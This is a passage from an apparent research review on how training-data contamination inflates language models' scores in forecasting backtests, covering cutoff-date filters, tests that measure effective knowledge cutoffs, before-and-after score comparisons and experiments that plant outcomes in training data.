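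The opening-date rule is more likely to exclude long questions. If a question opened in February 2025 and resolved in February 2026, *WorldReasoner* can keep it for Gemini 3 but not for DeepSeek V4 or GPT-5.4. If it opened in January 2026 instead, it can be kept for all three models. About half of the benchmark's questions have horizons of more than 90 days, so this affects much of the set.

A short period can also distort which answers appear. Among questions that opened recently and have already resolved, those that could settle early are more likely to have resolved yes, which gives a model the same kind of clue as in the Queen Elizabeth example. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, for example, is at risk because it could only have resolved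 yes by early 2024. Paleka and colleagues' remedy is to include only questions whose possible answers could all have been confirmed by the time of the test. This removes still more questions, especially those with distant deadlines.

Some researchers keep a possibly contaminated model in the comparison but reduce its score. Sousa, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Supporting Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, did this with a 2024 Portuguese medical exam. They deducted 5% for a medium risk of contamination and 10% for a high risk, and treated a knowledge cutoff after the exam's creation as a reason for concern. They kept the penalty small because contamination is hard to prove. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score for accuracy and cost fell from 72.90 to 65.61 but remained the highest. Because they chose the percentages without measuring how much any model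 had gained from contamination, the reduced score doesn't estimate how the model would have done without it. In a forecasting backtest, where a model may know many of the outcomes, a 10% reduction could be far too small.

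## Tests of where a model's knowledge ends

A filter that uses a disclosed cutoff date is only as accurate as that date, so several research groups have tried to measure where a model's knowledge ends. They test the model on material from successive months and look for the point where its performance drops, called the effective cutoff. It can fall before the disclosed cutoff, because the model retains little from the last months of its training data, or after it, because the developer published a cautiously early date.

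### Comparing a model with old versions of a page

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction between effective and reported cutoffs for individual sources such as Wikipedia. The researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, instead of asking models questions. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured perplexity on the openings of the articles, dropped the most extreme scores and averaged the rest. They treated the month with the lowest average, whose versions the model fits best, as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

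The researchers mainly chose models with public or well-described training data so they could check the results. Three model families, including Pythia, were trained on a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. The RedPajama models had the lowest perplexity on versions from 2019, although their training data includes a copy from March 2023.

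This mismatch arises partly because new web crawls contain old text. Most large training sets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 2023 crawl still contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023.

The other cause is that developers remove duplicates imperfectly. Their software can fail to match two copies of an article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers. RedPajama's data contained the same article about the actor Adam Sandler ten times. The older versions therefore outweigh the newest copy, which usually appears once. The reverse happened with Pythia, whose developers deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. A version trained without those repeats fit older articles best.

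RedPajama also shows why such a date is unsafe for filtering backtest questions. A researcher who used 2019 as the limit would accept questions about the following three years, although the model was trained on a Wikipedia copy from 2023. The method finds the version that dominates the training data, which may be much older than the latest one.

A later test found that the method has become less accurate. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's estimates with the known cutoffs of 13 models that had not gone through post-training. The average error was 2.71 years. It was six months for the oldest models, whose data ran up to 2020, and 55 months for Llama 3.1 8B.

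Their own method uses verb tense. They give the model a phrase such as "In 2021 there" and check whether the next word is more likely to be a past-tense verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). The estimate is the first year for which the past tense is less likely. The average error falls to 0.85 years, still far too large for a filter with a buffer of a month or two. Both methods also rely on a model's word probabilities, which outsiders often cannot see for commercial models.

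### Asking about dated news

Researchers can test any model by asking it questions. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) has 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers picked the questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates and removed those that a model could answer from a calendar or from earlier news. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

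To find the cutoff, they ordered the scores by date and ran a change-point algorithm, which divides the sequence into stretches with different averages. The algorithm adds a division only if the improvement in fit outweighs a fixed penalty, so a model can have one drop, several or none.

Three dates conflict for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024 as the cutoff OpenAI declared, but they measured a drop in September 2023, and the model's own answer was September 2021. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024, not July, so the measured date is nine months earlier than the developer's.

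A backtest should use the developer's date. GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.72 out of 2 before the drop, even though it knew that period best, and 0.19 afterwards. Guesses and scoring errors may explain the later score, but so may a little knowledge from late 2023 and 2024. Pęzik and colleagues accept that OpenAI may have included some data from that period.

A model's size can also affect the measured date. Google declares a cutoff of August 2024 for both the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the larger model's last drop came in May 2024 and the smaller model's only drop came in January.

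Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before Anthropic's declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop marks the end of the original pretraining, with a smaller amount of later data added. But in their results, twelve models from nine developers had a first drop in February 2023, and so many companies seem unlikely to have finished a training phase in the same month. The questions after that date may concern less prominent events, or the companies may share a source of web text that has less material from after that date. Grok-4 kept a high average until late 2024, so the questions did not become harder for every model.

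A model that always guesses causes a different problem, because it never appears to reach its cutoff. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models only a date and asked 20 times for the direction of a market outcome. It then looked for the last month in which the model still tended to recall a direction. To rule out guessing, it reports a cutoff date only if the recalled directions are right more often than chance. This rule excluded three small Llama models, which were right 43–50% of the time, while the 70B version was right 68% of the time.

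Across the 15 models in the study, the measured cutoffs spanned 22 months and were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. A measured cutoff can also be later than the disclosed date if the disclosure is partial. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a disclosed date of about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and cites Jia's estimate of July 2025. Both can be right because the May date covers only some of the training data.

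### A monthly test of financial facts

*FinCutBench*, by Li and colleagues, is the most detailed of these tests. It has 9,000 questions with four options each, covering the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. Each month has 200 questions, half in Chinese about the Chinese market and half in English about the US market. The questions are divided equally among four subjects: the economy and public policy, industries and supply chains, movements of whole markets, and movements of single assets. In one question, the model must choose which of four days in August 2024 had the lowest S&P 500 close.

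The researchers assign each question to the month its answer became public. They try to exclude facts that a well-informed person could have worked out beforehand. Models answer each question three times without tools. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The analysis begins with the model's release month and the 12 months before it. The researchers first test whether accuracy declined. They split the period in two at every possible point and check whether accuracy in the earlier part was higher than both 25% and the accuracy in the later part. If the test finds no decline, or the later steps give an unstable date, they add six earlier months and try again. Each new attempt must meet a stricter threshold, 0.05/[j(j + 1)] for attempt j. The thresholds add up to at most 0.05, so the chance of finding a decline where none exists is at most 5% per model.

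The test is deliberately conservative. With one question per fact and n questions in each part, the p-value for a drop of size d is at least exp(−nd²). With four months on each side, n = 800, and the minimum p-value is about 0.0003 for a drop of 10 percentage points but 0.14 for a drop of 5 points, which is too high to count as evidence of a drop. A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest is right with probability 0.25 + 0.75k. A 5-point drop therefore corresponds to knowing about one answer in 15, which is enough to contaminate a backtest but too little for this test to detect.

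If the test finds a decline, the researchers fit a curve with a flat high level H, a straight descent and a flat low level L. Between the last high month S and the first low month B, the fitted accuracy in month t is

A(t) = L + (H − L) × (B − t)/(B − S).

They try every permitted pair of S and B, keep the pair with the smallest squared error, and report B as the boundary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, S is November 2025 and B is June 2026. Its fitted accuracy in March 2026 is still three sevenths of the way from the low level to the high one.

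Each flat section must last at least two months. The researchers repeat the fit with a minimum of three low months and accept the result only if neither date moves by more than a month. They then draw 1,000 new samples from the questions and repeat the whole procedure on each to measure how much the boundary depends on which questions are included.

Four older Qwen2.5 models answered the same questions as a negative control. They were all released before the months in question, so they could not know the answers. Between the first and last four months of GPT-6 Astra's period, its accuracy fell by 50.2 points and the older models' by 3.9. Later questions being harder to guess therefore explains little of Astra's decline. The comparison is less informative about whether later facts are harder to remember, because the older models score near 25% throughout and have almost no room to fall.

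### Measured and disclosed dates

The table compares the boundaries with the developers' knowledge cutoffs. The last two columns show the range that contains the middle 90% of boundaries found in the new samples, and the share of all 1,000 samples that gave exactly the reported month.

| Model | Disclosed knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary | Range in new samples | Same month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
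| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 | 32.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 | 68.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | none | June 2026 | June–July 2026 | 58.2% |
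| Qwen3.8 27B | none | March 2026 | February–June 2026 | 72.0% |

The boundary comes four months after the disclosed cutoff for Sol, two months after it for Astra, and in the same month for Claude and Gemini. The two dates are not quite equivalent, because the boundary is the first month at the low level and measurable knowledge ends before it. Astra's fitted curve is above its low level only through May, one month after OpenAI's disclosed cutoff. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, measurable knowledge ends in February, one month before the disclosed cutoff.

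Astra's result is the strongest evidence here that a disclosed cutoff can be too early for a backtest. Almost every new sample gave the same month, and OpenAI's filing shows that it collected data for the model until August. A researcher who relied on the 30 April date without a buffer would accept questions from May, when the model could still answer questions at a rate above its low level.

Sol's date is much less certain. Li and colleagues label its range "Tight" because it spans no more than six months, but only 38.5% of the new samples put the boundary within a month of June, and about 52% put it in April or earlier. A March boundary would mean that measurable knowledge ended in February, which is consistent with OpenAI's date. June was the latest month the procedure could return, because Sol's test period ended in July and the low level had to last two months. The closely related GPT-5.6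 Luna has the same boundary, which appeared in 92.9% of its samples. This supports the June date for Sol if the two models share most of their training data.

The test can miss later training data, as it did with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's accuracy fell from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February, which is close to guessing, and that boundary matches Anthropic's reliable knowledge cutoff. Anthropic says the training data runs to July 2025, but the test found no clear sign of the last five months. A model may therefore have seen data from after its measured boundary, though the boundary can still show that a disclosed date is too early.

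Some models have no usable boundary. Qwen3.5 4B showed no significant decline over more than three years of questions. Two larger models from the same family, released eight days apart, had boundaries in April and December 2025, and the December boundary varied by almost a year between samples.

### Why a denial is weak evidence

Asking a model for its cutoff is quicker than any of these tests, but the answer is often wrong. Pęzik and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly gave October 2023 and two versions of Llama 3.1 correctly gave December 2023. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, although Anthropic's date was August 2023. Grok-4's answer was about a year too early.

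Experiments on how models identify the current year suggest a reason. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the small model OLMo 2 named widely scattered years before post-training. After the first stage of post-training, it always named 2023, the most common year in the post-training data. A system prompt with a different year changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by the model's verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model's statement about dates can therefore change while most of what it learned stays the same. This fits the earlier case of GPT-5.4, which repeated the wrong cutoff given in its system prompt.

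A model's denial that it knows about a particular event is not much more reliable. Li and colleagues gave five models the same 1,800 questions from January to September 2026 in two forms. One required a choice among four options, and the other also let the model answer that it did not know. The table shows the results for three of the five models.

| Model | Correct when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Correct when it chose to answer |
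|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |

When it could abstain, Astra gave a correct answer only 3.5% of the time. If it had known only those answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 28% when forced to choose. It scored 53.8%, which by the same formula as before corresponds to knowing about 38% of the answers and guessing the rest. Astra may instead have had partial knowledge of many answers, enough to rule out one or two options but too little for it to answer when it could abstain. The months fall on both sides of Astra's boundary, so the result does not mean that it knew half of the facts from after its cutoff. But a model that answers "I don't know" often has usable information. A forecasting question is closer to the forced form, because the researcher requires a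 probability.

In an early forecasting study, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether post-training had given versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 released in November 2023 any knowledge of events after their training cutoffs. They asked both models about 20 major events from June to September 2023. For every event, the models either said they did not know or invented an answer. As a check, the researchers asked the GPT-4 model about 20 events from before its April 2023 cutoff, and it got all of them right.

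The check shows that GPT-4 could answer such questions about events clearly within its stated knowledge, but not that it would have revealed any knowledge of later ones. The invented answers are better evidence of ignorance than the refusals, since a model that tries to answer and fails isn't withholding the answer, but Halawi and colleagues do not report how many there were of each. The sample is also small. Even if GPT-4 withheld nothing, no correct answers in 20 attempts is compatible with a model that could answer questions about up to 14% of such events (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

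The earlier GPT-4o example, in which changing the cutoff in the prompt turned a denial into the correct date of the Biden–Xi meeting, suggests the opposite but is just as hard to interpret. Paleka and colleagues note that officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November, after the model's documented cutoff. The reply also named the correct setting, an Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco, but the model could have guessed both the setting and the date. Questions with less predictable answers, such as the score of a particular match, would have been a better test.

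### Different dates for different subjects and languages

A model's knowledge may end at different dates for different subjects, and an overall boundary averages over them. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis for each subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's boundary was March 2026 for whole-market movements, June for industries and August for the economy and public policy. They found no decline for single assets. GPT-6 Astra's boundaries were closer together, ranging from May for whole markets to July for the economy and policy.

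Facts about the economy and policy are the most similar to typical forecasting questions, and several of the models know them up to a later date than other facts. This may be because many articles repeat an interest-rate decision, while few mention the exact return of one stock. It may also be because models can partly predict economic figures from earlier months' figures. The researchers tried to exclude predictable questions, but they acknowledge that models may sometimes infer answers from the options. Some of the apparent knowledge from the final months could therefore be good forecasting.

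The amount of coverage matters within a subject too. Shah, Ye and colleagues asked models more than 197,000 questions about the finances of US companies and found that the models answered more accurately about larger companies (*Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, 2025). In the study by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-4 had the option to answer "I don't know" and correctly answered 39% of resolved forecasting questions on politics but only 9% of those on arts and recreation.

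The boundary also differs between the Chinese and English questions. Sol's is June 2026 for the Chinese questions but March for the English ones, and the March date matches OpenAI's disclosed cutoff. Gemini 3.8 Flash also has a later boundary in Chinese (May) than in English (March), while Haiku 5.5 has an earlier one in Chinese (March) than in English (May). The Chinese questions are all about China and the English ones all about the United States, so the differences could come from the language, the market or both.

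A model's knowledge therefore fades at different times for different subjects and languages, so no single date describes where it ends. For example, if a backtest of Haiku 5.5 includes a question on a US interest-rate decision from July 2026, the model may know the answer, because its boundary for the economy and policy is August. Its overall boundary of June would suggest that the question is clean.

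## Forecast scores before and after the cutoff

Knowing many facts from a given month may not improve a model's forecasts much. To measure the effect on forecasts, researchers compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model learned outcomes in training, its Brier score should be lower on the earlier questions and rise sharply at the cutoff.

The main alternative explanation is that the later questions are harder. Zhang and Stadie add another, which they call recency. Training data that ends in June includes recent polls for a July election, but not for one the following March. A model's forecasts can therefore get worse for events further past the cutoff, even if its training data included none of the outcomes.

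### Jumps at different dates

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues told nine models to ignore what they knew, and also looked for signs of harder questions. Of the 477 questions, 201 resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff and 276 after the latest. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, which is barely better than answering 0.5 every time.

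Forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question scored nearly the same on the two sets, at 0.232 and 0.243. This is weak evidence that the later questions were not much harder. Both scores are close to 0.25, so the early forecasters knew little about either set, and their scores don't show much about which set was harder.

The timing of the decline is better evidence. Even with the instruction to ignore later knowledge, GPT-5.1's quarterly score worsened after its September 2024 cutoff, rising by about 0.13, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 after January 2025. If the questions had become harder in late 2024, both models should have done worse at the same time, but their declines came one quarter apart. A decline that all models share at one date is much weaker evidence, because anything else that changed then could have caused it, such as who wrote the questions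 or how far ahead the forecasts were.

The gap also varied by subject, as contamination predicts. With the instruction, it was 0.111 for politics and geopolitics but only 0.010 for business, where most company figures get far less coverage than elections and wars.

Recency is harder to rule out as an explanation for DeepSeek's much better scores on questions from the last quarter of 2024. Li and colleagues argue that the two models' cutoffs were equally close to those questions, but GPT-5.1's training data ended before the outcomes and DeepSeek's ended after nearly all of them. DeepSeek could therefore have learned the news that led up to each outcome as well as the outcome itself. The models in this study were supposed to use neither, but in a backtest with a forecast date in November 2024, a model could fairly use news from October.

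### Accuracy on the questions that a filter removes

*WorldReasoner* removed the questions that opened before each model's cutoff and measured how much the model's accuracy changed. GPT-5.4, without search tools, fell from 69.2% to 52.7%. GPT-4o, which lost only two questions, went from 53.3% to 53.4%. The last column shows each model's accuracy on the removed questions, calculated from the published totals.

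| Model | Disclosed cutoff | All 120 questions | Questions kept | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69.2% | 52.7% of 55 | 83% of 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 65.0% | 54.4% of 68 | 79% of 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 60.0% | 52.9% of 68 | 69% of 52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 67.5% | 66.7% of 108 | 75% of 12 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.3% | 53.4% of 118 | 50% of 2 |

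GPT-5.4's accuracy was 30 percentage points higher on the removed questions. The samples are small, and the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. *WorldReasoner* attributes the difference to memorized facts.

The dates make this doubtful. Most of the benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, after GPT-5.4's disclosed cutoff of August 2025. The filter uses opening dates, so it removes a question that opened in June 2025 and resolved in January 2026, even though training data that ends in August cannot contain the answer. GPT-5.4 could have memorized such an outcome only if OpenAI added later material before releasing the model in March 2026.

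The changed mix of questions may explain part of the fall, since many of the removed questions ran longer and may have been easier. Gemini 3 Pro's results are consistent with this. It got 66.7% of its 108 remaining questions right, and 53 of those were questions the filter removed for GPT-5.4. But Gemini may also be a better forecaster than GPT-5.4.

### Declines without contamination

Zhang and Stadie tested whether the before-and-after comparison gives false alarms. They measured how much better each model did than the crowd of human forecasters on the same question:

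s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here c is the crowd's probability, P is the model's probability and Y is the outcome, so a positive s means the model beat the crowd. Comparing the model with the crowd partly corrects for differences in difficulty between questions.

For each of five leading models, they took the questions their 30-day filter had accepted and split them at the median resolution date. If the cutoffs are right, neither half can contain memorized outcomes, but four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Anyone using the ordinary comparison would have reported contamination in all four.

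Zhang and Stadie attribute these gaps to recency. When they restricted all five models to questions from March to July 2026, after every published cutoff, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. They cite this test to support treating the published cutoffs as the end of all training data, but the support is weak. If GPT-5's data ran several months past its published cutoff of September 2024, the extra outcomes would have improved its scores on questions from that winter but not on questions from spring 2026. Undisclosed training data would therefore produce the same pattern as recency. Repeating the test with release dates instead of published cutoffs would help separate the two explanations.

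Scores can also decline long before a cutoff. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that uses language models to write forecasting questions from each day's news. They tested models on 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions.

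Much of this decline came before the models' training cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff is April 2024, got 81.2% of the true-or-false questions right for 2020, 74.4% for 2023 and 64.3% for 2024. GPT-3.5's cutoff is September 2021, but its accuracy barely changed afterwards, from 60.1% in 2021 to 59.4% in 2022. In the multiple-choice results, the clearest change in trend came around September 2021 for all the models, whatever their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suggest that training datasets contain more text from before then.

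Dai and colleagues also turned the task into reading comprehension by giving the models the news article that contained each answer. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later questions. Not knowing the outcome therefore can't explain that decline. They suggest that the models' knowledge of the world was out of date. The questions may also have changed, because the researchers switched to newer models to write them in October 2024.

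Counting refusals as wrong answers can also create a decline in accuracy. Dai and colleagues scored refusals this way, and Mixtral 8x7B often refused. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell to 36.0% in 2024, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Similar scores before and after the cutoff aren't conclusive either. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 propose five research ideas for each topic and checked whether later papers pursued any of them. The model had at least one success in 74.4% of cases in an earlier period and 72.8% in a later one, a difference well within chance. They do not conclude that the benchmark is free of contamination, because the two periods also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish skill from recall. For example,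 if a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.12, its score without contamination could be anything from 0.12 to 1.

### Recall that doesn't improve the forecast

A model may know an outcome when asked directly but not use it in a forecast. Li and colleagues tested this in *FinCutBench* with the quarterly earnings of 50 US companies. In the recall test, they gave the model only the company and the quarter and asked for the actual earnings per share. They accepted answers within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. In the forecasting test, they gave the model the financial information available the day before the quarter began and asked for a prediction. An older Qwen2.5 model again served as a control, answering the same questions.

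GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87.33% of the results that companies published before its measured knowledge began to decline, but only 31.33% of those published after its measured boundary. Its recall fell by 46.67 percentage points more than the control's. Sol's forecasting error also more than doubled, from about 0.14% to 0.30% of the share price, but the control's error rose slightly more, so Sol's forecasts did not get significantly worse relative to the control. Without the control, the doubling would have looked like strong evidence of contamination.

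Sol probably worked from the figures in the prompt instead of recalling the result. It might not do so for a yes-or-no question about a famous event, where the wording alone can prompt recall of the outcome. The test could also have missed a small effect. There was weak evidence of one in GPT-5.6 Luna, whose share of forecasts close to the true figure fell by 12.33 points more than the control's. But Li and colleagues made many such comparisons and did not correct this result for multiple comparisons.

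The models' other task was to sort 30 assets into three groups by expected return. The score was the correlation between a model's grouping and the actual returns. After their boundaries, four newer models' average score for US assets fell by 0.331 relative to the control. The corresponding drop for Chinese assets was only 0.051 and was not significant.

Most of the fall in the US result has a cause other than lost knowledge of returns. The four models averaged about 0.05 above the control before their knowledge declined and about 0.28 below it afterwards. Losing that knowledge should bring a model down to the control's level, not far below it. The later period also covered just three months for three of the four models, so a few unusual months in the market could have had a large effect.

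### Forecasts of cancer trials

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) asked four models whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed or stopped early. The main set contained 675 trials that had already ended. To test whether the models knew these trials, Fezzi described each trial's design without its name and asked for its number in the public registry. The models gave the correct eight-digit number for 43% to 69% of the trials, which they could not have done by guessing.

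Fezzi scored the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen completed trial a higher probability of completion than a randomly chosen stopped one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The results below come from prompts that omit the number of patients, because the registry updates that figure after a trial stops, which reveals the outcome.

| Model | Published cutoff | Main set, 675 trials | Final status from 1 December 2025, 136 trials | Final status from 1 July 2026, 43 trials |
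|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | none | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |

Every model did much worse on the 136 later trials than on the main set. Claude's score fell almost as much as GPT-5.5's, even though 93 of the later trials reached their final status before Claude's cutoff. The decline therefore did not follow each model's own cutoff, whereas in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* it did. The later trials differ in kind from the main set and may simply have been harder to forecast, so the lower scores are not necessarily evidence that the models had relied on memory for the main set.

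Fezzi then compared the two models. If memory gave Claude an advantage, its lead over GPT-5.5 should be largest on the 93 trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen. Instead, its lead was 0.010 on those trials and 0.237 on the 43 whose outcomes neither model could have seen. The larger lead is probably partly noise, because only nine of the 43 trials stopped early. Claude's training data may also contain little from the months just before its cutoff. Fezzi concludes that remembered outcomes do not cause the differences between the models, but all of the models could still remember many trials.

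The audit also shows how easily a before-and-after test can use the wrong date. Every trial in the main set had finished collecting its main data before Claude's cutoff, and the models identified the most recently posted trials about as often as the oldest. Grouping the trials by the year researchers posted their results therefore doesn't create an unseen group. Claude's scores were almost flat across these groups, but this isn't evidence against memorization, because widespread recall would also produce flat scores.

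### Planting outcomes in the training data

The true amount of contamination is unknown in all of these comparisons. Experiments that add a known amount of contamination to the training data can show how much it improves a score and whether the usual tests detect it.

The Hubble project trained pairs of models from scratch, adding the questions and answers from standard tests to the training data of only one model in each pair. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the results by how many copies of each test item the training data contained. For models with 8 billion parameters, one copy raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, 16 copies by 20.7 points and 256 copies by 40.3 points. These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so the results don't show the effect on forecasting scores.

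Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026, an artificial cutoff. One copy's documents stated the outcomes. The other copy's documents were matched but had the outcomes removed, so it gained the same background knowledge without the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each of 988 questions a dose of 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents that stated its outcome.

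The two copies' Brier scores were almost the same at a dose of zero. One document improved the contaminated copy's average score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 documents by 0.063.

The benefit was very uneven. At 64 documents, it was 0.010 for the fifth of questions that the clean copy forecast best and 0.128 for the fifth that it forecast worst. Zhang and Stadie explain this with a formula for the improvement on a single question:

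improvement = b × w(2 − w)

Here b is the Brier score that the model would get without contamination, and w is how far the leaked information moves its forecast towards the outcome, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). For the earlier forecast of 0.6 on an event that happened, moving a quarter of the way to the outcome (w = 0.25) improves the score by 0.07. For a forecast of 0.95, even perfect recall improves the score by only 0.0025. Leaked information therefore inflates a backtest most when the outcomes are surprising. The formula matched most of the results but predicted too large an improvement on the hardest questions, where the model used the documents less.

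The experiment also provides a rare check on the before-and-after comparison. The contaminated copy's advantage over the crowd dropped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, while the clean copy's dropped by 0.012. The comparison showed the contamination but overstated its effect, which was a true average improvement of 0.024 per question.

Part of the excess came from a side effect of the training. Since 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the contaminated copy lowered its probabilities by about nine percentage points on all questions, including those the planted documents didn't cover. This did little harm to scores before the cutoff, where most answers were "no", but it worsened the later scores by 0.028 because more than a third of those questions resolved "yes". One can't tell from a gap between earlier and later scores whether contamination improved the earlier ones or worsened the later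 ones. Real training data is less concentrated than these documents, so the side effect is probably smaller outside the experiment.

### Adjusting a score for contamination

If researchers can estimate the average improvement from contamination, B, they can correct the score. They add B to a Brier score or subtract it from an accuracy. Zhang and Stadie estimate B by comparing the model with a control that can't have seen any of the outcomes:

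B = (model's later score − its earlier score) − (control's later score − its earlier score)

Scores from Li and colleagues' *Simulated Ignorance Fails* can illustrate this, although neither paper makes the calculation. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, they scored about 0.23 and about 0.21. This gives B = (0.23 − 0.136) − (0.21 − 0.204) = 0.088, so DeepSeek's adjusted score for late 2024 is 0.224, which puts it slightly behind GPT-5.1 instead of ahead.

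The calculation assumes that, without contamination, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. But DeepSeek had more recent background knowledge about late 2024, which probably accounts for some of the 0.088, so the adjusted score is probably too harsh.

The estimated inflation can depend on which model is used as the control. Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation in a Qwen3.5 model when the control was GPT-5, chosen because the two models' scores changed similarly over time on clean questions. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate rose to 0.055. A weak model gains little from recent news, so the stronger model's ordinary advantage on questions near its cutoff looks like contamination.

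The cutoff can take the place of a control. If a model's scores would change smoothly over time without contamination, a sudden jump at the cutoff must come from contamination. But the jump measures contamination only for questions close to that date. Correcting a whole backtest also requires an assumption about how the model would have scored on older questions without contamination, and Zhang and Stadie found that their data on coding problems did not support that assumption.

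### What carries over to closed models

For a commercial model such as GPT-5.5, outsiders don't know how many training documents report each outcome and have no copy of the model trained without those documents, so they can only look for the same patterns. Zhang and Stadie tested DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 against two models with later cutoffs and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. The smallest jump the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, so it would probably have missed an improvement of 0.024, the average in the planted experiment.

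A closer comparison did find a jump for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 made before anyone knew the outcomes, so those forecasts can't be contaminated. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124. This is the best evidence in these studies of contamination in a current commercial model, but it relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The jump also can't be used to correct GPT-5.5's score, because the jump in the planted experiment was about twice the true improvement and nobody knows the ratio for GPT-5.5.

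The same method gave clear results on programming problems with known release dates. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its own. Neither rate dropped significantly at the other dates tested.

The general pattern from the planted experiments probably applies to closed models too: more reports of an outcome should mean more inflation, especially when the outcome was a surprise. The exact figures transfer less well, because they come from a short period of extra training on one model, with documents written to state the answers. A backtest also mixes questions with very different amounts of coverage, since a presidential election result appears in a vast number of articles and a local planning decision in perhaps two.

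For this reason, even an accurate estimate of B doesn't identify the contaminated questions. If the average improvement over 200 questions is 0.05, the model may have gained 0.05 on every question, or 0.25 on 40 questions and nothing on the other 160. The adjusted score is the same in both cases, but in the second case most of the questions are clean, and the average doesn't show which ones.

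## What agreement between models could show in principle

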